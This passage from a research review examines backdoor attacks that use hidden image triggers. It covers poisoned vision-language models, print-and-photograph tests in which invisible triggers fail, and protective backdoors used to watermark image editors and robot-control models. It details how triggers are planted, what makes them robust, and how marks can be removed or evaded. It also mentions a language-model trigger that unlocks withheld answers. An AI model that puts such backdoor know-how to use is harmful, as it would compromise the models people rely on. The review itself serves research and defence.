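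By 2025 researchers had moved from attacking models trained for experiments to attacking models in published apps. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, extracted 89 neural networks from a collection of 38,387 Android apps. They attacked 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they could determine, including models for traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia. A StegaStamp-style encoder produced the triggers. The attacker here has more power than ISSBA's, because they retrain a copy of the model and replace the original in the app.

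The average attack success rate was 96.4%. Average clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.22% to 91.15%, but individual models changed more. Five became more accurate, perhaps because of the extra training images, while the pneumonia model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 85.3%. Simpler triggers were almost as successful as the encoder, with 95.3% for a white square and 95.6% for random faint noise, so the main reason to use the encoder is stealth.

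Wei and colleagues illustrate the danger with a smart camera that checks for weapons and has had its model secretly replaced. When the trigger appears in the scene, the camera labels a rifle as a mobile phone. But their experiments added triggers only to digital images, so they don't show whether either trigger would work when photographed. The white square might well work in such a scene, but it is much less certain that the encoder's residual would.

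Two attacks from 2026 target vision-language models, which answer in text when given a picture and a question or instruction. Neither uses a StegaStamp-style encoder. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) made a trigger by mixing the strengths of some of a picture's wave patterns with those from another picture. They did not change the waves' positions, which preserves most of what the picture shows. They tested the attack on small open models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA), with 40% of the training examples poisoned. A triggered picture made the model insert the attacker's text into an otherwise normal caption.

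On one set of photographs, the attack success rate was at least 98.4% for all three models. On a more varied set, it was 89.3% for BLIP-2, 83.6% for InstructBLIP and 54.5% for LLaVA. Prodhan and colleagues also applied two kinds of damage that a camera causes, though they did not use a camera. The table shows the results on the first set.

| Model | Undamaged | After JPEG compression | After blur |
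|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

The same trigger survived blur fairly well in one model and almost disappeared in another, so robustness depends on the model as well as the picture. When Prodhan and colleagues restricted the trigger to coarse waves, it worked in 50% to 56% of cases, compared with 4% or fewer when they used only medium or fine waves. This reliance on coarse waves should help the trigger survive a camera, which mainly damages fine detail, but the blur results show that it is not enough. Detection also varied between models, with Beatrix scoring an AUROC of 0.99 on BLIP-2 but only 0.58 on LLaVA.

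The other attack comes closer to what StegaStamp's decoder does. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, trained models on pictures with a smaller picture pasted into the corner, paired with a caption for the smaller one. The models learn to describe whatever is in the corner. After training, the attacker can choose a new caption and compute a faint pattern that affects the model's vision network much as a picture matching that caption would. Unlike ISSBA's trigger, which is only present or absent, this pattern also determines what the model writes.

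The attacker can compute the pattern with a public vision network and doesn't need the victim's own model. In the faint version, no pixel value changes by more than a set limit, for example 8 or 16 grey levels. Lin and colleagues added their triggers to files from standard photograph collections, so this attack, too, has not yet been tested with a real camera.

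## What happened when invisible triggers were printed and photographed

The experiments with StegaStamp-style triggers described so far used only digital images. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) printed and photographed pictures carrying triggers from ISSBA and seven other attacks. For pictures of dogs, ISSBA's attack success rate was 99.4% on image files and zero on photographs of prints.

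### The recapture test on dogs and food

Wang and colleagues used photographs of 15 dog breeds and 11 kinds of food. The attacker's label was "Maltese dog" for the dogs and "bread" for the food. For each attack, they trained a ResNet-18 network with a poisoning rate of 5%. They then added the trigger to new pictures, printed them, and photographed the prints with an iPhone 12 in natural light from 30 to 40 cm away.

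The table gives the attack success rate on files and on photographs, then the clean accuracy on photographs of unmarked prints. The last row shows the researchers' own trigger, an ordinary object that software adds to the picture.

| Trigger | Dogs, files | Dogs, photos | Clean accuracy, dog photos | Food, files | Food, photos | Clean accuracy, food photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA (hidden string) | 99.4% | 0% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
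| BadNets (black-and-white grid) | 99.6% | 0% | 88.1% | 99.6% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Blended (faint cartoon overlay) | 97.3% | 26.2% | 83.3% | 93.5% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| BPP (fewer colours) | 91.3% | 9.5% | 71.4% | 96.5% | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Input-Aware (new pattern for each picture) | 99.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 98.5% | 0% | 76.7% |
| SIG (broad stripes) | 83.6% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 95.3% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| TrojanNN (semi-transparent stamp) | 99.1% | 7.1% | 78.6% | 97.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
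| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.6% | 76.2% | 33.3% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| VSSC (red flower or nuts) | 95.7% | 97.6% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 66.7% |

After the images were printed and photographed, the trigger had little effect on the ISSBA network. The network classified the dog's breed correctly in 76% of photographs with the trigger and 81% of those without it.

Even visible triggers could fail after being printed and photographed. The BadNets grid measured 30 by 30 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture and was clearly visible on the paper, but it also scored zero on the dogs.

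WaNet, an apparent exception, reached 76.2% on photographed dogs, but its clean accuracy there was only 33.3%. The network may have reacted to the recapture itself, because WaNet's trigger slightly bends the whole picture, and photographing a print also slightly bends and softens it. In another run, with 10% of the food pictures poisoned, the network labelled 97% of the triggered photographs as bread and classified only 3% of the unmarked ones correctly, about the same figures as if it had labelled every photograph as bread.

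### How much a few dozen photographs can show

Wang and colleagues describe the phone, the light and the distance, but do not give the number of prints. They probably used 42 prints of dogs and 30 of food, because every figure for photographed dogs in the table is a multiple of 1/42 and every figure for photographed food is a multiple of 1/30. That would be three pictures from each of the 14 breeds and 10 kinds of food that were not the attacker's label.

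ISSBA's trigger failed in all 42 photographs, while the red flower worked in 41 of 42, a difference too large to be explained by chance. If ISSBA's true success rate had been 7%, a set of 42 would contain no successes only about 5% of the time, so its true rate under these conditions was probably lower.

The food result is less precise. Two successes in 30 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%, and the trigger may not have caused either of them. The network misclassified 14 of the 30 marked photographs, and each had ten possible wrong labels. If those errors were spread evenly, one or two photographs would be labelled "bread" even if the trigger had no effect.

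Wang and colleagues repeated the test with another network, VGG-19, and with a poisoning rate of 10%. ISSBA scored zero on the dogs in all three extra runs. On food it scored 17% in two runs and 30% in the third, which is more than it would score if errors were spread evenly across the classes. Either part of the trigger survived, or the network tends to choose "bread" when it mislabels a photograph. The share of unmarked prints labelled as bread would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports only the network's accuracy on those prints.

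The test also used only one phone at one range of distances, and Wang and colleagues do not name the printer or give the size of the prints. More photographs of the same kind would not remove these limits. A different printer might preserve more of the mark, as the commercial press did in StegaStamp's darkroom test.

They also applied one kind of damage at a time to image files. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, and strong blur also disabled some visible ones. The JPEG quality settings ran from 1 to 30, much harsher than the 50 to 100 in StegaStamp's training. The noise was milder than StegaStamp's, with a standard deviation of up to 28 grey levels compared with 51. ISSBA's classifier therefore failed at noise levels that StegaStamp's decoder is trained to handle.

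### A red flower in place of a hidden pattern

Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker should use a visible trigger that looks as if it belongs in the picture, rather than an invisible one. Their VSSC trigger is an ordinary object that few people would suspect, such as a red flower beside a dog. Image-generation software adds the object, varying its size, position and lighting to suit each picture.

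The flower trigger's 97.6% success rate after recapture overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the printed flowers were made by the same software as those in the training data. The researchers also collected 100 photographs of real objects for each trigger. With ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 65% for real red flowers, 61% for dog harnesses, 60% for nuts and 62% for strawberries. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the success rates were between 81% and 89%. A real flower must resemble the generated flowers closely enough to activate the backdoor, though it does not have to match a particular pattern of pixels.

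In a test of how noticeable the triggers are, forty people who had been told how each attack works judged ten poisoned and ten unaltered pictures per attack. They were wrong about 34% of the time with ISSBA, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so its marks are partly visible to people who know what to look for. They were wrong 51% of the time with VSSC, but in that task they had to tell added dog harnesses from real ones.

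The flower was also harder to remove than ISSBA's trigger. In tests on image files, five methods for repairing backdoored networks left the flower's attack success rate between 16% and 88%. Four of the five cut ISSBA's rate to about 22% or less, and the fifth had no effect on it.

### Object detectors and faces

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Wang and colleagues trained some detectors so that the trigger made every object vanish, and others so that it turned every label into "aeroplane". They used two types of detector, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The table shows selected results at a poisoning rate of 10%.

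| Trigger and detector | Vanished, files | Vanished, photos | Mislabelled, files | Mislabelled, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA, YOLOv4 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 83.7% | 10.5% |
| ISSBA, Faster R-CNN | 91.9% | 0% | 72.6% | 1.3% |
| BPP, YOLOv4 | 79.8% | 29.4% | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| SIG, YOLOv4 | 98.0% | 80.3% | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| SIG, Faster R-CNN | 92.0% | 41.6% | 94.4% | 75.6% |
| Lemon (VSSC), YOLOv4 | 96.5% | 98.7% | 81.5% | 79.8% |
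| Lemon (VSSC), Faster R-CNN | 70.1% | 59.2% | 87.8% | 94.1% |

The 39.9% rate for vanished objects suggests that ISSBA partly survived on YOLOv4, but a detector can also miss an object because the photograph is poor. The BPP results indicate how many objects might vanish for this reason. After recapture, BPP changed almost no labels, so its trigger had evidently stopped working in that test, yet 29.4% of objects still vanished in the test for vanished objects.

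YOLOv4's average precision, a measure that combines missed objects and false detections, supports the same conclusion. It was still 71% on ISSBA's photographs, which would be hard to reach if the detector had found no trace of 40% of the objects. Many were probably detected too weakly to count as found. Again, there is no count from unmarked prints for comparison. Mislabelling is better evidence of a trigger's effect, because blur alone is unlikely to make the detector label a dog as an aeroplane, and ISSBA's effect almost disappeared on that measure.

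The result was the opposite in face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The backdoor makes any face with the trigger match one chosen person. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned, ISSBA's attack success rate fell from 89.1% on files to 78.2% on photographs of prints. WaNet and SIG scored 48% to 49% on files and about 48% on photographs, so a trigger with no effect might score close to 50% on this test. If so, ISSBA still kept roughly three quarters of its effect above that baseline after printing and photographing.

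There are two plausible reasons. Software found and aligned each face before it reached the network, and this would undo much of the tilt and shift that a camera introduces. ISSBA's residuals were also almost interchangeable between faces, and a network that responds to another face's residual may also respond to a slightly damaged one.

### How a small shift disables a trigger

Wang and colleagues followed the printing method of *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, the 2021 study in which moving a small square by two or three pixels cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. In that study, Li and colleagues also found that darkening the square's grey pixels sharply reduced the success rate, while lightening them had little effect. A printer can change both a trigger's position and its brightness, so printing may weaken the attack in both ways at once.

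They then tested whether such changes could serve as a defence. One method shrinks a picture by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. The defender does not need to know the trigger or alter the network. The table shows the attack success rate on VGG-19 for a trigger of 3 by 3 white pixels. The last column gives the rate for a network trained on poisoned pictures that were mirrored, shrunk and moved at random.

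| Change to the picture | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained on varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and moved | 22.7% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and moved | 1.6% | 100% |

Shrinking by four pixels also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. This defence works only against an attacker who has not prepared for it. Varied training also raised the success rate of a fainter square after four-pixel shrinking from 1.8% to 98.7%.

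*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, includes heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the answer. When the picture was intact, the network with ordinary training relied on the square. After the picture had changed, it relied on the outline of the object instead, as a network without a backdoor would. The network with varied training kept relying on the square.

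Its training setup may also make the ordinary backdoor look more fragile than usual. Many training programs randomly shift and crop pictures to make a network more reliable, but the researchers added the square after this step, so it always appeared in the same place. If an attacker supplies only the pictures, the victim's own training program may move the trigger around and make the backdoor sturdier.

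For the camera test, the researchers photographed some printed pictures from near and far. They also photographed pictures unlike any in the training data. The network with varied training labeled all of them "deer", the attacker's label, while the ordinary network gave the true labels. This agrees with the results on image files, but the researchers used only a few prints and reported neither the number nor a success rate. The square was also visible, so the test provides little evidence about whether a hidden pattern would survive printing.

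### Why printed codes survive and printed triggers fail

StegaStamp's decoder recovered about 98% of the bits from printed pictures, but ISSBA's network usually missed its trigger, even though it only had to detect that the trigger was present. ISSBA's marks were about as strong as StegaStamp's, so strength does not explain the gap. The two systems also differed in how the reading network and the encoder were trained and in the size of the pictures, and any of these differences could matter.

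StegaStamp's decoder is trained on damaged marks, while a network attacked with ISSBA is trained on intact ones. The visible triggers are the best evidence that this difference matters. A camera could hardly lose the BadNets grid, so the grid almost certainly reached the network but didn't activate the backdoor. In the 2021 study, varied training alone raised the success rate of the same square from 1.6% to 100%. The red flower probably benefits similarly, because it looks different in every training picture.

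Wang and colleagues trained their networks on pictures that were cropped, resized and mirrored at random, so a small shift or change of scale should have done limited harm. Blur, noise and changes in colour and contrast are more likely causes, because the training they describe did not include them.

An encoder trained only on undamaged images can hide its string in detail that printing destroys, which leaves the classifier no signal to respond to. StegaStamp's encoder hid its string in such detail when it was trained without distortions.

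It is unclear whether ISSBA's encoder had this weakness. Li and colleagues, who developed ISSBA, followed StegaStamp's settings but do not mention a distortion layer. The instructions for their published code include a ready-trained encoder but do not mention distortions either. Wang and colleagues ran ISSBA with SCLBD's *BackdoorBench*, a toolkit for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. Its instructions treat making ISSBA's marked pictures as a separate step and do not show whether the encoder had the weakness.

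The detector results suggest the kind of pattern matters. SIG's stripes form six broad waves across the picture, which blur and compression should barely affect. On Faster R-CNN, the stripes changed 75.6% of labels after recapture, compared with 1.3% for ISSBA. But the stripes were more than twice as strong as ISSBA's usual marks, so the comparison doesn't show how much their breadth helped. They also mostly failed on the photographed dogs, which suggests that resisting blur and compression is not always enough.

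ISSBA's original pictures had 50,176 pixels (224 by 224), while StegaStamp's had 160,000. A smaller picture gives the encoder less room to spread its signal, but StegaStamp has to divide its pixels among 100 bits, while ISSBA's trigger can use the whole picture to convey one fact.

Wang and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. ISSBA's trigger survived best on faces, whose pictures were only 160 pixels wide, and almost disappeared on Faster R-CNN, which took pictures of 600 by 600 pixels. These tests differed in many other ways, but they give no sign that larger pictures would help the trigger survive.

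The evidence is strongest that the failures come from the reading network's training, which can make even a plainly visible trigger fail. The encoder may also contribute, and picture size is probably a minor factor. Alignment may matter too. StegaStamp's software straightens a print before decoding it, and faces were the one case in which software aligned the pictures and ISSBA largely survived.

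Researchers could separate these causes by checking whether the mark is still in the photograph. They would photograph marked and unmarked prints, train a new network to tell the photographs apart, and test it on prints it had not seen. If the network succeeded, the mark had survived and the backdoored classifier had missed it. If it did no better than guessing, even after training on many examples, the printer and camera had probably destroyed the mark.

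A test of the encoder would compare two versions that differ only in whether their training included distortions, using the same classifier for both. A second comparison would change only the classifier's training, and a third would change only the number of pixels, keeping the printed size and the strength of the mark the same. A few hundred photographs per comparison would give much more reliable results than 42. Unmarked prints would show how often the classifier gives the attacker's label without a trigger.

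### What researchers have tested since 2025

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that printed an invisible trigger and photographed it. The main direct evidence is therefore still the collapse in Wang and colleagues' test, which used a few dozen photographs and attacks designed for image files.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026) observe in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that invisible triggers can stop working even before printing, when the images are saved as JPEG files. This can happen to the poisoned training data, in which case the network may never learn the backdoor.

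Researchers have tried to make hidden triggers sturdier. *Poison Ink* (2021) describes a trigger that follows the picture's structure, which remains recognisable after common changes to the file. But Abbasi and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that making a trigger harder to see often makes it more fragile, and they recommend that studies report both properties.

Recent physical tests have mostly avoided the problem by using triggers that a camera can easily record. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers with patterns like QR codes on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packages. The researchers varied the angle, distance and lighting, bent some stickers and partly covered others. *FIGhost* (2025) describes triggers made of pixel changes as difficult to use in the physical world and uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs instead.

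## Watermarks used as triggers on purpose: protected photographs and robot models

People might also want a model to react to a hidden mark to protect their work. A photographer could mark a picture so that AI software will not edit it, and a company could train a secret response into its robot-control model to prove later that a copy is stolen. In both cases the developer trains the model in much the same way as an attacker would.

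### An image editor that will not edit marked pictures

InstructPix2Pix, a model released in 2023, edits a picture according to a written instruction, such as one to turn a church into a mosque. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan retrained the model to return one fixed picture whenever its input carried a watermark, regardless of the instruction.

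InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In training, software adds noise to the picture the editor should produce. The network then has to predict that noise, given the noisy version, the input picture and the instruction. Chen and colleagues ran this training in two branches:

- **Backdoor branch:** the input picture carries the watermark, and the picture to produce is always the same fixed image.
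- **Clean branch:** the input picture is unmarked, and the picture to produce is the correct edit.

Each branch adds two penalties to the loss, one for errors in the predicted noise and one for pixel differences between the result and the picture the editor should have produced:

L = L_noise(backdoor) + L_pixel(backdoor) + L_noise(clean) + L_pixel(clean).

Both penalties mattered. With StegaStamp marks and only the noise penalty, the attack success rate was 62.4%. With only the pixel penalty, it was 95.8%, but the editor followed ordinary instructions much less well. With both, it was 95.6%, and the editor followed instructions about as well as the original. However, its edits strayed further from the input picture than the original's, with a similarity score of 0.76 compared with 0.82. Some of that change may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison was with the released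 version of InstructPix2Pix, not a copy retrained on clean pictures.

The paper presents this as an attack, but in its main example an owner protects a photograph by marking it before posting it, and the editor then won't alter it. This protection works only if the editor's developer agrees to build in the response, and it has no effect on other companies' editors. An attacker would have to get the response into someone else's editor. Poisoned training data alone might not be enough, because the pixel penalty is a change to the training program. The 62.4% rate is probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve by supplying only data.

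*GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) had proposed a purely protective version three months earlier. Older tools such as PhotoGuard (2023) add a faint disturbance to a photograph that disrupts an unaltered editing model, but compression or noise can weaken the effect. With GuardDoor, the developer retrains the editing model to produce a black image from protected pictures. An AI model rated the protection from 0 to 10, based on how much the edits differed from those of unprotected pictures and how much their quality dropped. GuardDoor scored 10.0 on intact files and 8.2 after JPEG compression, while PhotoGuard scored 5.6 and 4.5.

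### Why some watermarks make better triggers

Chen and colleagues compared three watermarking systems: StegaStamp and RoSteALS, which appeared earlier in this report, and VINE, a newer system designed to survive AI editing. Every marked picture carried the same 100-bit message. They trained on 10,000 pairs of pictures, with a poisoning rate of 10%, and tested on 1,000 pairs. The table adds the average pixel change that each PSNR implies.

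| Watermark | PSNR | Change in grey levels | Attack success rate | Unmarked pictures that set off the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 31.9 dB | 6.5 | 95.6% | 0% |
| RoSteALS | 28.4 dB | 9.7 | 89.4% | 0.3% |
| VINE | 37.9 dB | 3.3 | 55.2% | 11.4% |

The faintest watermark was the worst trigger, but strength alone does not explain the order, because RoSteALS changed the pixels more than StegaStamp and still did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that what matters is how far the mark moves a picture inside the model. InstructPix2Pix first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation. For a picture x and its marked copy x_w, the distance is

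r = ‖E(x_w) − E(x)‖,

where E is the compressing network. StegaStamp had the largest distances, which fits its success rate.

The explanation is plausible, since the rest of the editor receives only these compressed numbers, and a mark that compression has removed cannot affect it. But with three watermarks, the one with the largest distance would also have the highest success rate one time in three by chance. The three tests also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained StegaStamp themselves but used ready-made versions of the other two watermarks, and they trained the VINE editor with smaller batches.

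Distance also doesn't measure direction. If a watermark moved every picture a long way but each in an unrelated direction, the editor would have nothing consistent to learn. At higher poisoning rates, RoSteALS almost caught up with StegaStamp, though it also set off more false responses. Its distances had not changed, so a smaller distance may only mean that the editor needs more examples. A better test would vary the strength of one watermark and keep everything else the same.

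### What simulated damage does to the response

Chen and colleagues tested the StegaStamp and RoSteALS editors on pictures damaged to the levels used in WAVES, a standard set of tests for watermarks. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Damage | StegaStamp | RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Part of the picture erased | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
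| Noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

As protection, this is weak. Ordinary cropping would leave about four in five StegaStamp-marked photographs open to editing.

The main experiments used only image files, and nobody printed a marked picture and photographed it. The simulated results suggest that the editor would do badly in such a test, because a handheld camera tilts, resamples and blurs the picture, which is similar to the damage that the editor handled worst. ISSBA's triggers failed in a similar way after real recapture.

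Rotation and cropping move a mark but leave most of its pattern intact, so the most likely cause of those failures is that the editor's training included no displaced marks. The blur result is harder to interpret, because blurring may have destroyed the pattern. Chen and colleagues do not mention using a distortion layer when they trained StegaStamp, and their marks were fainter than the original StegaStamp marks, so their marks may also be less robust.

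Running StegaStamp's decoder on the same damaged files would have helped separate these causes, although in Google's test the decoder also missed most marks after severe spatial changes.

### Could an innocent picture set off the response?

Many photographs may soon carry watermarks for ordinary reasons, such as recording their origin. An image editor that reacted to every watermark would refuse legitimate edits. Chen and colleagues counted false responses only on unmarked pictures, so they did not test photographs carrying someone else's message.

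In an experiment described in their appendix, they trained editors on several messages, each paired with its own fixed picture, and the success rate stayed stable as they added pairs. An editor can therefore learn to tell messages apart when its training requires it. But in the main experiment every marked picture had the same message, so the editor, like ISSBA's classifier, may have learned to react to any mark from that encoder.

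Even an editor trained on several messages may respond to others. It could tell four messages apart using two well-chosen bits and ignore the other 98, in which case any message would match one of the four. If it instead compared all 100 bits and accepted up to 20 errors, a random message would match a given trigger less than once in a billion times. The experiments don't show where between these extremes the editor falls. Marking some pictures with random messages and putting them in the clean branch would push it towards comparing all 100 bits.

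A picture with no watermark can also set off the response. In the StegaStamp editor, no unmarked pictures did so before JPEG compression, but 8.3% did afterward. If a service with that error rate received a million compressed photographs, 1% of them marked, it would correctly refuse about 8,500 marked photographs and wrongly refuse about 82,000 unmarked ones.

GuardDoor has a different problem because its trigger contains no message. To protect a picture, the developer passes it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the picture, leaving a faint trace. Zeng and colleagues used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator. Stable Diffusion produces every picture with the second half of the same network, so its pictures probably carry a similar trace. Someone who generated a picture and then tried to edit it might therefore get a black image.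 The published tests used faces and paintings, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### The 2018 idea of proving ownership with a backdoor

The use of backdoors for protection goes back to *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). A company that sells a trained network cannot easily prove that a rival's network is a copy, because a little further training changes all the numbers inside the copy. Adi and colleagues proposed planting a backdoor that only the owner knows about, to help prove ownership.

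Researchers chose 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label, and trained a network on them together with its normal training data. The network learned all 100 labels, while an unmarked network gave the chosen label to only 7 of the pictures. On a standard test with ten classes, the marked network's accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for the unmarked one. An unmarked network would match about ten of the 100 labels by luck, and the chance of it matching 30 or more is about one in 40 million.

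That calculation is valid only if the owner chose the pictures and labels before seeing the disputed network. Otherwise a dishonest claimant could take any network, record its answers to 100 unusual pictures, and present the list as a secret key. Adi and colleagues prevented this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner publishes it in advance, and nobody can read or change its contents before the owner opens it. Once the pictures are revealed, anyone who knows them can train the network to stop giving the chosen labels. The owner can keep several sets of pictures in reserve, or use a more elaborate protocol that proves the network's answers match the labels without revealing the pictures.

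In the 2018 tests, networks that had learned the pictures from the start of training kept nearly all of them through four kinds of further training. But when Ngo, Heng and colleagues tested five such methods, including the 2018 one, in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), all five lost trigger accuracy during further training. Retraining on the original data, without the secret pictures, sometimes restored trigger accuracy, in some cases to 100%. An owner could do this only if the accused company or a court allowed it.

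### How GuardVLA marks a robot model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. It is harder to prove who owns such a model than who owns an image classifier, because two independently trained models may move an arm in almost the same way to pick up the same bowl. A wrong response can also be dangerous, because the robot acts on it.

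*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardVLA, which deals with both difficulties by keeping the secret response out of normal operation. The owner uses a StegaStamp-style encoder to hide the same six-bit message, 010101, in every camera picture in the training data. The movements in the data stay correct, so the model learns its job from the marked pictures. For π0.5, one of the three models tested, the owner instead warps the pictures slightly according to a secret pattern.

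To check a suspected copy, the owner first confirms that it can still do its tasks. The owner then replaces the projector, which converts the vision network's output into a form that the language network accepts, and swaps the part that produces movements for a classifier. The classifier outputs the probability that the model carries the watermark, and the owner averages this probability over many trials.

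During this check, the model receives ordinary, unmarked camera pictures. The replacement projector acts as the trigger, so no camera has to capture the hidden message. GuardVLA therefore avoids the problem that makes ISSBA fail when its images are printed, but it also provides no evidence that a robot would react to a printed mark.

The owner trains the projector and classifier with two comparison models. A clean model learns from unmarked pictures, and a noise model learns from pictures with random messages other than the secret one. Part of the training loss is

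L = max(0, d(clean, noise) − d(clean, marked) + 0.5),

where d is the distance between the features that the projector produces for two models. The loss reaches zero only when the marked model is at least 0.5 further from the clean model than the noise model is. The noise model is there so that the check responds to the secret message and not to hidden messages in general, which is the safeguard missing from the image-editing study.

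The table gives the range of results across four sets of tasks. For π0.5 there is one overall confidence figure for each model.

| Model | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, marked | Confidence, marked | Confidence, clean | Confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.4% to 99.6% | 91.8% to 99.4% | 99.7% to 100% | 0% to 0.6% | 0% to 0.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.8% to 98.6% | 93.4% to 98.4% | 99.9% to 100% | 0% to 0.5% | 0% to 0.4% |
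| π0.5 | 90.8% to 98.4% | 94.2% to 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

These figures don't show whether the check depends on the hidden message. The projector and classifier learn to pick out one particular model, and any separately trained model differs a little inside, so they might have learned to recognise the protected model even if its training pictures had been unmarked. Sun and colleagues could test this by training a projector and classifier to pick out an unmarked model. They could also train a second model from scratch on pictures carrying the same message, to see whether the check flags it as a copy.

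### How often GuardVLA would accuse the wrong model

The owner sets the threshold from the scores of the clean and noise models. For a target false-claim rate δ, the threshold is the score that only a share δ of them exceed. Because a finite sample can mislead, Sun and colleagues add a margin:

false-claim rate ≤ δ + √(ln(2/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of scores and β is the chance that the bound itself fails. Ten tasks, with 50 trials each and ten scores per trial, give 5,000 scores per model, or 10,000 for the two. With β at 5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the formula cannot guarantee a rate below 1.4% however strict the target.

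A larger difficulty is that all 10,000 scores come from two models, while a real dispute would involve a third. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained without the special projector gave the noise model a score of 0.02% but gave an alternative official clean model 98%, which would have been a false accusation in a real dispute. With the projector included, the clean model scored 0.01%.

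Testing many unrelated models would be more convincing than collecting more scores from the same two. If none of 300 such models produced a false match, the owner could be 95% confident that the true false-match rate was below about 1%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, offer an alternative that needs no retraining. They hide a secret key in the random numbers from which a robot model generates its movements, and later estimate those numbers from the movements. They tried 1,024 wrong keys and set a threshold that one wrong key in 1,000 would pass. The right key still passed every time. This is a much more thorough test of confusion between keys than GuardVLA's. They still warn against relying heavily on the method in legal settings.

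### Further training and the missing robot

GuardVLA's mark survived every attempt by Sun and colleagues to weaken it. They trained one marked model on a different set of tasks and another to work with one camera view instead of two, and confidence stayed near 100% in both cases. It also stayed near 100% after the three treatments below. The model used for those treatments completed 96.8% of its tasks beforehand.

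| Treatment | Tasks completed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights with only 4 bits each | 86.4% | 100% |
| Training a student model to imitate the original | 93.2% | 100% |
| Training the model specifically to evade the check | 86.6% | 100% |

The imitation test was easy for the mark to survive, because the student started as an exact copy of the marked model and trained for only 400 steps. A thief with more resources could train a fresh model on the original's movements, and that model might well lack the mark. In the evasion test, training counted evading the check only a hundredth as much as doing the tasks. Sun and colleagues also prove that the mark survives if further training changes the model's weights by a small enough amount, but the proof does not show how much training a real model could take before exceeding that limit.

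The check works only if the accused company lets the owner swap parts of its model, which it may refuse to do. Preparing the check also requires three full training runs, which took about 680 hours of GPU time in one example, compared with about 230 for an unprotected model. Liu and colleagues object that backdoor marks need a separate trigger for each customer, which would multiply this work.

All of GuardVLA's tests took place in LIBERO, a simulator in which a virtual arm moves objects such as bowls and soup tins, so the camera pictures were computer-generated. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) tested a mark on a real wheeled robot. Their mark is a secret rhythm in the small random variations of the robot's movements, which they detected with motion-capture cameras. It needs no backdoor and no access to the model. However, Liu and colleagues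 found that a mark confined to a narrow band of frequencies, as this one is, can be found and filtered out with little effect on the robot's performance.

### Is a protective backdoor still a backdoor?

The objection is that a secret response makes a model less trustworthy, whatever its maker intended. Someone else may discover the trigger, and a customer who finds a backdoor cannot easily tell whether it is harmless. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a collection of tests for useful backdoors in language models, includes a trigger that unlocks medical answers the model otherwise withholds. The paper treats this as access control, but anyone who learned the trigger would have the same access. *Cert-LAS* (2026) notes that many triggers used to mark image generators are hard to keep secret because they are odd words or patterns.

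Sun and colleagues reply that GuardVLA separates normal operation from the ownership check, and that only legitimate developers or trusted organisations should carry out checks, under clear rules. The separation is a good answer to the worst fear, that a stranger could make the robot misbehave by showing it something, because activating the response requires replacing part of the model. A person with that much access could do worse damage directly. The answer is weaker for an extension in which the replacement parts make the arm follow a distinctive path as proof of ownership. That movement would be unsafe near people, although Sun and colleagues ran it only in simulation.

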